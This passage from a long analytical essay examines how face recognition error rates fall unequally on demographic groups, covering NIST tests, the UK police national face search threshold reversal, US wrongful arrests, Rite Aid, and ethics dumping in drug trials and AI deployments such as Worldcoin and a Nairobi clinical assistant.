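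Searching a large database is different, because the program has to reject every single person in it. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a database of N people is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST illustrates this with an imaginary database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose that one comparison in 100,000 gives a false match for women and one in 10 million for men, and that nobody matches the opposite sex. A woman who isn't in the database then has an 18% chance of a false match, and a man has a 0.8% chance, even though the database holds four times as many men. Parker's point about tiny rates is therefore a good defence of checking a passenger against a single passport, but not of checking passers-by against 100,000 faces.

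False matches also add up when a system is used often. In another of NIST's examples, a casino checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, but the casino will wrongly flag about five of its 10,000 daily visitors. The US Federal Trade Commission said the face recognition system that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used in its shops produced thousands of false matches. According to NIST's guide, unequal false positives harm the airline, among others, when a system controls boarding, but they harm "bystanders" when it searches a watchlist.

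This arithmetic has exceptions. Some algorithms adjust their scores to the database they are searching, and a few keep their false positive rate almost constant as the database grows. Investigators can also ignore the threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, for example 50. A search for anyone who isn't in the database then returns 50 wrong candidates, so differences between groups in the algorithm's false positive rate no longer matter. Parker uses this to defend the industry. But the result then depends on the person who looks through the candidates, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often do this badly and that their accuracy varies with the sex and race of the faces.

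### Training data or customers?

In 2019, NIST found that algorithms developed in the United States had high false positive rates in verification for Asian, African American and Native American faces. But some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. Several Chinese algorithms made few errors with East Asian faces, sometimes fewer than with white ones, and NIST later reported in slides that some had higher false match rates for Europeans. East Asian faces can't be inherently harder for a computer to tell apart, because some developers have no special trouble with them.

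Patrick Grother, who led the study, suggested training data as a possible reason but stressed that he and his colleagues hadn't investigated causes. A developer in China can easily obtain photographs of Chinese people, and training a network on many East Asian faces gives it more practice at telling them apart.

A developer in China also has mostly Chinese customers. A camera system in Shanghai that kept confusing people with one another would be useless to its buyer, who would soon complain. As with Alibaba's models in Chinese, explanations based on data and on customers therefore predict the same result. People who walk past the camera bear the risk of its errors and have little power over the developer, but they benefit because the buyer, who has leverage, needs the system to work on their faces.

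The newer search results separate the two explanations a little. Serving East Asian customers does not seem to be enough to close the gap, because two other companies in the region have not closed it. The algorithm from Kakao, a South Korean internet company, wrongly matched East Asian women in about 1 search in 16, as often as Clearview's did, and the one from Inspur, a Chinese computer maker, did so in about 1 in 8. The database contains three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but Kakao's algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women about 25 times as often. Kakao and Inspur may have trained on the same mostly Western photographs as many of their competitors. If so, the training data matters more than the developer's location or customers.

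Megvii's results also fit the data explanation better. Its algorithm makes errors almost equally often with East Asian and Eastern European women, although Europe isn't its home market, and at least 20 times as often with South Asian women. White faces are plentiful in public collections of photographs, so a Chinese company can get them without having many European customers. South Asian faces may be scarce in the photographs that Megvii used.

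A lack of data can be the immediate cause of a gap and still not excuse the developer. More than 40 million African Americans live in the United States, so American developers whose algorithms had high false positive rates for them could presumably have obtained enough photographs with consent and some money. African Americans can also vote and sue there, which gives them more leverage than people in Ghana have, though evidently not enough to prevent the gap. American Indians had the highest false positive rates in the 2019 mugshots, but they are a much smaller group, so fixed costs and a real shortage of photographs are more plausible reasons in their case.

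NIST now says false positive rates are unequal because developers don't train their algorithms on diverse data and don't train them to equalise those rates between groups. The second cause is a choice of goal, which developers can change. In 2019 Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups in search algorithms from several developers, including Idemia, which had publicly explained how it achieved this. An older Idemia algorithm that still appears in the chart reverses the usual order, with false matches in about 1 in 200 searches for Eastern European men and 1 in 1,600 for East Asian women.

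### Does publishing the error rates close the gap?

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports the results of an August 2018 repeat of the *Gender Shades* test, which covered the original three companies and two others.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Errors for darker-skinned women, first study | Errors for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
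| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Because the companies improved so quickly, it is more likely that nobody there had made these errors a priority than that scarce data or a hard task had held them back.

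It is harder to say whether public pressure caused the improvement, mainly because of the blank cells in the table. If Amazon's error rate had fallen to 31% from, say, 50% without anyone naming the company, then naming companies would explain much less of the improvement than it seems to. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and IBM ended up not far ahead of Kairos. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed, so some of their improvement may be specific to photographs like those in the benchmark.

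Naming a company also both tells it about a fault and embarrasses it in public. IBM, Megvii and Microsoft received their own error rates, while Amazon and Kairos could only have read that competitors had a problem they might share. Amazon and Kairos could have run the test themselves, but either didn't or didn't act on the result. An average error rate would not have alarmed them. Amazon's was 8.7%, less than a third of its rate for darker-skinned women.

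The audit is therefore good evidence that the gap resulted from too little effort, and weaker evidence that a lack of leverage caused it. The pressure came from two researchers and the press, not from the women whose faces the products misjudged. Buolamwini worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Gebru at Microsoft, and few of the people affected could have drawn as much attention.

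NIST has since tried to create this kind of pressure for recognition. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page now lists, for each verification algorithm, the highest and lowest false match rates across five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and the ratio between them. At least one company, Paravision, uses its result in marketing, stating in *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* that in June 2023 its algorithm had the lowest worst-case false match rate in the world "by a substantial margin". Advertising this gives the company a commercial reason to reduce errors for the worst-affected group, even if nobody in that group buys its product.

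But misses still get much of the attention. When NIST updated its verification results in March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* praised the American company ROC for having the fourth-lowest miss rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs. Miss rates matter most to many buyers, so a trade publication would naturally lead with them.

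Buyers can also reduce false positives by raising the threshold. NIST advises them to set it for the group with the highest false positive rate, instead of relying on a developer's recommendation that may come from tests on a different population. This also reduces false positives for the other groups, but the system will miss more true matches.

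## Who chooses the error rate when police search for a face?

In autumn 2024 British police chiefs raised the match threshold on their national face search because its errors fell much more heavily on some groups than on others. The next month they reversed the decision.

The search covers about 19 million photographs of people in custody, which forces across the UK share through the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, often using stills from security cameras, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator checks the photographs that the software returns, and an investigator is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. The software comes from Cognitec, a German company, but the police set the match threshold.

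### A test with actors and police cadets

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the software in winter 2023, and the National Physical Laboratory reported it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, including some people from acting agencies and some teenage police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 reference images, which showed equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. Nearly all of these images were real custody photographs from London.

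In 3,513 of the searches, the reference images included another photograph of the same volunteer, so the software could find the right person. In the other 3,914 they didn't, so any match it returned was a false positive. The table gives the results as errors per 10,000 searches.

| Threshold | Correct matches missed | False positives, all volunteers | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
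| 0.90 | 810 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 270 | 10 | 40 | 990 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 1,310 | 320 | 620 | 3,850 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 3,260 | 1,490 | 2,680 | 7,160 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for any group. At 0.8, its false positive rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned a match, was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for black volunteers overall. For black women it was 9.9%.

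The exact ratios are uncertain. The laboratory ran roughly 1,600 of these searches for white volunteers, so a rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false match. Only 60 of the volunteers were black women, and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. But chance can't explain the overall gap between white volunteers and the others (p < 0.001).

Police searches also differ from the test in ways that change the rates. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which makes false matches more likely. It probably contains far more white men than black women, since in the arrest figures the laboratory used, white men made up 69% of arrests and black women 1%. That would raise the error rate in searches for white men and narrow the gap. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras.

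### Who is harmed by a wrong result?

A false match puts the person in the database whose photograph comes back at risk. It doesn't directly harm the person in the submitted picture, who may even benefit if the police go after someone else. The National Physical Laboratory makes this distinction, and gives becoming a potential suspect as an example of the harm. It counts a system as equitable if groups' error rates don't differ, if the differences aren't statistically significant, or if the differences are "inconsequential" for the people affected. It tested only the software, so its results don't show how many wrong matches a human reviewer would catch.

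The people at risk didn't choose to be in the database, and many of them never faced charges. Computer Weekly reports that an official review estimated the database held "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully kept custody images, and that a former biometrics commissioner thought there were probably several million.

The risk to people in the database depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software, because false matches tend to share the suspect's sex and ethnicity. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly returned as the top result if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests, using a threshold of 0.7 and its own balanced set of photographs:

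| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top results |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the wrong results is about nine times their share of the searches, while white men's share of the wrong results is less than half their share of the searches. White men still account for the most wrong results because the police search for them so often. The laboratory concludes from calculations like this that whom the police choose to search for can matter more than bias in the software.

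Officers' choices about whom to check can be unequal too. In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities were 24% of those whom officers selected for face checks by phone in 2025, but about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In these checks, an officer photographs someone in the street, so that person bears the risk of a false match.

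### A month at the higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes what happened next, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

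The reported figures count all possible matches, whether right or wrong. Out of every 100 searches, 42 that used to produce a lead no longer did, and 14 still did. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If police searches had behaved the same way, at most about 15 of the leads before the change would have been correct, so nearly all of the 42 lost leads would have been wrong. The police probably lost a larger share of correct matches than the laboratory did, because a correct match scores lower when the picture is blurred. They would have had to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many identified the right person to know how much larger.

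The rival explanations for unequal safeguards don't explain the reversal well, because the chiefs knew about the fault and already had an easy way to reduce it. The forces that used the search could complain to the council and get the decision changed within weeks. The people in the database didn't know about either decision, so they had no chance to object. Black and Asian Britons have leverage over the police in general because they can vote and sue, but they couldn't use it against a problem they hadn't been told about.

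The data protection regulator, the ICO, didn't know about the bias either. Its deputy commissioner wrote in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and called this disappointing. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025).

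The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police used. But the Home Office has disclosed that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the software did so in 97.4% of searches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. The police were therefore probably using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gap between groups is large.

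### The case for accepting more false matches

A higher threshold also harms people. If the software misses a rapist whose photograph is in the database, the police may catch him later or not at all, and he may attack someone else. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes an attacker whom police caught within 48 hours with the help of a face search. People harmed by a missed match have no more say over the threshold than the people in the database.

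The rate of missed matches also differs by race. At a threshold of 0.9, the software missed 17% of correct matches for black men, 9.5% for white men and 1% for Asian men. To the extent that offenders and their victims come from the same communities, black victims would lose most from the higher threshold.

The best argument for a low threshold is that a missed match can end an investigation, while a wrong result may take an officer only a minute to dismiss. On this view, the police should let the software return too many faces and rely on people to reject the wrong ones. The Home Office relies on this human review in its defence, saying that a trained user and an investigator must both assess every possible match and that no decision depends on the software alone. The police chiefs' documents also recorded that, up to November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of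 the database.

However, the police could have chosen a setting between the old one and the strictest one. In the test, raising the setting from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false positives for black women from 990 to 120 per 10,000 searches, while the system missed 160 more correct matches per 10,000. The numbers would be different for police photographs, but the forces could have measured the trade-off on their own cases.

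They could also have used better software. The police version, 5.5, dates from 2020, and Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the test results came out. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares the company's entries in NIST's tests. The false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 entry to 0.5% for one from 2024. Neither entry is exactly the police version or the latest one, and 0.5% is still high for a large database. But Cognitec's marketing manager told the publication that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias.

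London's Metropolitan Police and the South Wales force already had software from another company, NEC. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* summarises their tests of it, which found no difference between groups in searches of this kind. So developers had made progress that the national database wasn't using.

Upgrading the database may have been harder than buying a newer version. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), the authorities abandoned attempts to modernise the Police National Database because the work failed to meet acceptable "time, cost and quality standards". That could explain why the police kept the old software, but not why they went back to the old threshold.

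### What changed in 2026?

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use face searches, and the inspectors published their findings on 11 November 2026. They found that some investigators didn't know a search result was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before officers acted on it. Others knew this but didn't always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny. Officers also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

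These findings weaken the argument for a low threshold, which assumes that reviewers will reject wrong matches. They don't refute it, because the inspectors described failures in some cases but didn't measure how often reviewers let a wrong match through. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had itself encouraged wider use in 2025, when it urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check images against the databases before closing an investigation.

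Nobody has announced a new threshold, but the inspection's figures make it almost certain that police had not returned to the stricter setting used in 2024. Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software. That is about 24,000 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the national database, so both figures probably cover much the same searches. Under the stricter setting, only 14% of searches had returned a match.

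The replacement software is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it in operation early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should be in use that year. On 4 November, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces will roll it out "from next year". That is more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

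The new algorithm, from the French company Idemia, which did well in NIST's tests, looks much better than the old one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and custody photographs. Idemia's scores are on a different scale. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and never returned a wrong person.

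The errors return at lower thresholds. With the threshold at 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for black women and 3.2% for white women. This threefold gap is far smaller than the old software's, which was about a hundredfold at 0.8. It fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068), but the test can't settle much with so few volunteers in each group. The laboratory warns that a threshold low enough to allow false positives could make some groups more likely than others to come up in searches.

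The Home Office's announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias", but in the test this was true only at suitable settings, which may be harder to find in practice. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for a right one was 3,981, so a threshold between them separated the two groups perfectly. In a database a hundred times larger, some wrong matches will probably score higher, and with blurred pictures some right ones will score lower. If the two ranges overlap, someone will again have to choose between missed matches and false ones.

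That choice will probably stay with the police. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test promises recommended settings based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and monitoring once the service is running. But it also says the police can consider changing those settings "as a matter of operational policy". The council could therefore lower the new threshold for the same reason it lowered the old one.

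Outside supervision is growing, however. The data protection regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out government plans for a law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and in extreme cases the new body could seek a court order to stop a force from using it.

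A regulator that had to approve changes to the threshold might have prevented the reversal in 2024. A bias test before purchase wouldn't have, because the police had already bought the software and had the test results. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will judge whether a use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money.

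### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a poor image from the shop's security camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had nothing to do with. Because the search covered licence photographs, it could wrongly match people who had never been arrested.

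Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city paid him and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone. Suing gave Williams leverage over the police, much as it gave Starbuck leverage over Meta, but only after Williams learned that a face search had led to his arrest.

By March 2026, the public knew of at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face searches. Most of those arrested were black. CaraComp has also reported on a grandmother who spent six months in jail after a wrong match.

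These cases show that human review can fail, but not how often. American police don't publish a national total of their searches, so nobody can turn the nine arrests into a rate. The count also leaves out people who never learn that a search led to their arrest, and people whom police question and release without explaining why. A lawyer who demands the records may uncover a case that would otherwise stay hidden, so the known victims may not be typical.

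The racial pattern could arise because the software makes more false matches for black people, because police search for black suspects more often, or because they check the results less carefully. The count can't separate these causes, and more accurate software would remove only part of the problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

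Britain's lack of reported wrongful arrests is equally hard to interpret. If one search in 100,000 led to a wrongful arrest, British forces would make about three such arrests a year, and the people arrested might never hear of the search. Bot Mutiny reports that Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, told the Guardian that police weren't logging these searches, so people could become suspects without realising why.

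### Thousands of false alerts at Rite Aid

More is known about Rite Aid, the American pharmacy chain, because the Federal Trade Commission investigated it. Between 2012 and 2020 the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. The commission found that staff acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and accused them in front of others. The people they searched included an 11-year-old girl.

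According to the commission, Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it and had put many low-quality photographs in its list of suspects. In December 2023 the company agreed to an order that bans it for five years from using face recognition for security and requires it to delete the images it collected.

Shoppers had little leverage over Rite Aid, even though they could take their money elsewhere, because the company didn't tell them about the system and discouraged its staff from mentioning it. A customer whom a guard followed around the shop might never return, but had no way of knowing that the software was at fault.

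The commission found that false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Areas where white people weren't the largest group had about 20% of Rite Aid's shops, but about 60% of its shops with face recognition. The finding on false alerts compares neighbourhoods, so it doesn't give an error rate for black or Asian customers themselves. The total of several thousand false alerts also doesn't show how many people staff confronted, since one person could set off several alerts and staff could ignore some.

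## Are AI systems tried out first on people with weaker legal protection?

Rite Aid in effect first tested its face recognition on its shoppers. Developers of a new system eventually have to try it on people to learn how it behaves, and they risk the least by choosing people who can't easily refuse or sue. Drug companies have had the same incentive for decades, and their record is much better documented than that of AI developers.

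### Three precedents from medicine

In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, in northern Nigeria, the American company Pfizer enrolled 200 sick children in a drug trial. Half received its new antibiotic, Trovan, and half received ceftriaxone, the standard treatment. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. The families said nobody had told them that their children were in a trial or that the same hospital offered effective treatment free, according to *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ana, Koehlmoos and colleagues, 2013).

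These deaths don't show that Trovan was the worse drug. Pfizer told VOA, an American broadcaster, that Trovan had saved lives and had the highest survival rate of any treatment at the hospital. But Pfizer acknowledged in 2007 that some children in the comparison group had received only a third of the recommended dose of ceftriaxone. Underdosing put those children at risk and could have made Trovan look better than it was. According to *Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials*, Pfizer organised the trial in six weeks, while planning it in the United States would have taken at least a year. The epidemic was a reason to hurry, but Trovan was new as a treatment for meningitis, and an effective treatment already existed.

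Oversight also failed. Pfizer justified the trial with a letter saying that a Nigerian ethics committee had approved it. A Nigerian government panel concluded that the company's lead researcher in Kano had concocted and backdated the letter, according to *Paper* (CNN Money, 2006). Pfizer later admitted the backdating but maintained that it had acted responsibly and with the government's full knowledge. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) reports that the panel called the study an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug".

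Trials of cervical cancer screening in India are harder to judge, because the researchers were working on a disease that kills many poor Indian women. Three trials, the first of which began in 1998, tested whether trained health workers could screen for the disease cheaply, mainly by applying vinegar to the cervix and looking for abnormal tissue. The US government funded the trial in Mumbai, and the Gates Foundation funded two in rural districts. In *Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Cook and colleagues, 2018), Sandhya Srinivasan, Veena Johari and Amar Jesani object that 141,000 women in the comparison groups received no screening, and that 254 of them died of cervical cancer.

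The dispute is mostly about the *standard of care*, the treatment that a comparison group should receive. The critics say it was the Pap smear, a laboratory test of cervical cells that Indian hospitals had used since the 1970s. The researchers replied that India had no organised screening programme, so the women in the comparison groups got the care they would have got anyway. That was true for most of these women, but the argument has the ugly implication that researchers owe less to people whose health service is worse. The researchers also had a practical reason for the design, because a comparison with Pap smears would have shown whether vinegar was as good as a test most Indian women weren't getting, but not how much better it was than no screening.

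Screening would not have prevented all 254 deaths. In Mumbai, it cut deaths from cervical cancer by 31%, so roughly 30 of the 98 women who died in the unscreened group there might have lived if they had been screened. In the rural district of Osmanabad, a single round of Pap smears or vinegar tests did not reduce deaths compared with no screening, but a newer test for the virus that causes the cancer did. *Test group biases and ethical concerns mar New England Journal of Medicine* reports that 64 of the 31,506 women in the Osmanabad comparison group died, and that both local and international ethics committees had approved the study.

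The failure of consent is easier to establish. The US office that oversees federally funded research on people found that the women hadn't received enough information to give informed consent. In Mumbai, the English consent form described the tests for cervical cancer and where to get them, but the version in Marathi, the local language, did not. Women in the unscreened group may not have known which tests they could have sought elsewhere. The US office had no authority over the two Gates-funded trials, and India's drug regulator didn't have to approve any of the three trials because none tested a drug.

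The trials' researchers, Sankaranarayanan, Nene and colleagues, defend the design and consent process in *Response to article titled “US-funded measurements of cervical cancer death rates”* (2014). They accuse Eric Suba, an American doctor who criticised the trials, of distorting the facts, and warn that misinformation could delay screening for women who need it.

AstraZeneca's trials of the antipsychotic Seroquel offer the clearest evidence of why a company chose its trial locations. The company already sold the drug and wanted approval for a slow-release version. In one trial, patients with stable schizophrenia received either this version or a placebo, although effective drugs existed. *Ethics for Drug Testing in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Schipper and Weyzig, 2008) gives the estimated risk of relapse within six months as 68% on placebo and 14% on the drug. A 25-year-old man killed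 himself after 173 days on placebo, according to SOMO's *European citizens take bitter pill*.

An AstraZeneca spokesman told Schipper and Weyzig that almost all Western European ethics committees now refused such trials, while European and American regulators still required them. The company therefore had to look for patients elsewhere. Patients in Western Europe didn't need leverage over AstraZeneca, because a local committee could refuse on their behalf. Western European authorities then accepted the results of trials that committees elsewhere had approved.

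Companies ran trials in rich countries as well as poor ones. The trial took place in Bulgaria, India, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, and Poland was already in the European Union. In another placebo trial, of adolescents with schizophrenia, 24 of the 43 sites were in the United States. AstraZeneca pointed out that almost half the patients in the Seroquel trials that Schipper and Weyzig listed were in the United States and Canada. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to run trials abroad. Schipper and Weyzig cite savings of 40–60% for trials in India and much faster recruitment of patients.

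### From drug trials to "ethics dumping"

The European Commission coined the term *ethics dumping* in 2013 for moving research or data collection that would be unacceptable at home to a place with weaker rules or enforcement. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation from cases in which researchers don't recognise an ethical problem or the host country lacks the capacity to catch it. The placebo trial of Seroquel fits the description of deliberate exploitation well, because the company knew that committees elsewhere had objected. The Indian trials are harder to classify. Their critics say nobody could have run them in the United States, but the American office that criticised the consent process didn't find the unscreened group unethical.

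Several rules followed the scandals. *Content development footprints for the establishment of a National Bioethics Committee* reports that Nigeria had a health research ethics committee from the 1980s, but that it was dormant until the government established a new national one in 2007. India updated its clinical trial guidelines in 2019 in response to the screening trials, according to *Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026). The European Commission also backed a code of conduct for research in poor countries and uses it as a reference for projects it funds.

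The EU's main rule, which dates from 2004, requires a company that wants to sell a medicine in the EU to state that its trials abroad met the EU's ethical requirements. According to a presentation by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), those trials must follow principles "equivalent to" those of the EU's own law on trials. The rule was already in force when the Dutch regulator approved slow-release Seroquel in 2007. Schipper and Weyzig found that authorities paid little attention to ethics and that the public reports usually contained only the applicant's assurance. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the rule has given trial participants some extra protection, but concede that there is little data on its effect.

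### Elections, borders and iris scans

Writers on AI have applied the term very broadly. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, by Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, uses it for OpenAI's decision not to watermark ChatGPT's text, because this left other people to work out who had used the tool. That may have been a bad decision, but OpenAI didn't move anything to a place with weaker protection. A case is usefully comparable to the drug trials only if a developer exposed people to an unproven system and there is some reason to think it couldn't have done the same at home.

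Critics most often cite Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that profiled voters to target messages at them. It worked on Nigeria's 2015 election for a wealthy backer of President Goodluck Jonathan, and on Kenya's 2017 election for President Uhuru Kenyatta's side. The researchers Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued in 2020 that the company was testing tools it meant to use later in Britain and the United States, and that it chose Nigeria and Kenya partly for their weak data protection laws. Neither country had a general data protection law at the time. No ethics committee reviewed the work, since political campaigning doesn't count as research, and voters had no opportunity to consent.

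Cambridge Analytica's work on Kenya's August 2017 election can't have been a rehearsal for the Brexit referendum or Donald Trump's first election, because both had already happened. Nigeria's election did come before them, but the candidate the company supported, Goodluck Jonathan, lost, and nobody has shown that the company later used anything it learned there. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had relied mostly on widely available methods, and noted that the company's own staff worried about exaggerated marketing. Cambridge Analytica did take advantage of weak legal protection in both countries, but there is much less evidence that it was testing methods there to use elsewhere.

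The iBorderCtrl project ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of EU research money. Companies, universities and border agencies developed an animated border guard that questioned travellers through a webcam while software analysed their faces for signs of lying. They tested it in three EU countries, Hungary, Greece and Latvia, on volunteers who gave consent, and the results didn't decide whether anyone could cross a border. A reporter from The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered honestly, but it classified four of her 16 answers as false.

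In an early laboratory test with about 30 people, the software was right around three-quarters of the time. If a system this accurate questioned 100,000 travellers, 100 of whom were lying, it would catch 75 liars and wrongly flag 24,975 honest people. Most of those at risk in real use would be foreigners from outside the EU, who can't vote there and may hesitate to complain to officials who can turn them away. But the trial didn't involve these travellers, so it didn't test the system on the people with the weakest protection. The project's secrecy was a clearer failing. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for its documents, including its ethics reports, and the EU's courts let the funding agency withhold much of what he wanted.

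Worldcoin paid people to have their irises scanned. Tools for Humanity, an American company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, built a metal sphere that photographs a person's eye and issues digital proof that the person is a unique human being. The company began field tests in Kenya and several other countries in 2021, and used images from the tests to train its recognition software. Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company to stop in May 2023, but it carried on. After the official launch that July, Kenyans queued for tokens worth about $50, and some 350,000 had signed up by the time the government suspended the scans in early August.

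In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days. It held that the company hadn't properly assessed the privacy risks and that consent given in exchange for cryptocurrency wasn't valid. Poverty seems to explain the enrolment better than weak law, because Kenya had had a data protection act since 2019 and its government acted months before Spain's regulator halted the scans there. However, Kenya's enforcement was weak. American rules did protect Americans in one respect. The company scanned people in the United States but didn't offer them the tokens because it feared financial regulation.

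### Trying out a system is not the same as collecting data

Worldcoin both tried out a system on people and collected their data, two activities that the literature often merges. A trial exposes people to the system's mistakes, as when a doctor follows bad advice from a program. When a developer only collects data, the people who supply it may lose their privacy or receive nothing for valuable data, but a wrong diagnosis would harm somebody else, perhaps in another country and years later. The main danger in Kenya came from collecting iris scans, because people cannot change their irises as they would a password.

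The remedies can also conflict. A patient in a trial needs a fair comparison treatment, monitoring and a way to stop the trial if it goes badly, while someone whose records go into a training set needs control over how they are used and perhaps a share of the benefit. A general ban on collecting data in poor countries would protect people there from having their data exploited, but it would worsen the shortage of data that makes face recognition and language models less accurate for them.

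### The AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

In 2025 an American developer's system was tried out in Kenya in a very different way from the trial in Kano. Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, had built an assistant called AI Consult on one of OpenAI's models and adapted it to Kenyan guidelines and to diseases common in the area. It runs in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record, and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for something the clinician should reconsider before going on. The clinician still makes the decision.

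Researchers from Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant and others didn't. Independent doctors reviewed the records of a random sample of more than 5,000 visits without relying on the assistant's assessments. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. Penda estimated that using the assistant everywhere would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

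The gains depended on how Penda introduced the tool. At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. After colleagues coached them and managers tracked their responses, the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to about 20%, compared with about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. A test in California would have revealed little about how busy clinicians in Nairobi would react to the warnings.

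The reviewing doctors worked from written notes, so the assistant may have improved the notes more than the care. When staff followed up with patients, 3.8% of those in the assistant group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result and helped to write the study. PATH, an international health organisation, took on a randomised trial to measure the assistant's effect on patients.

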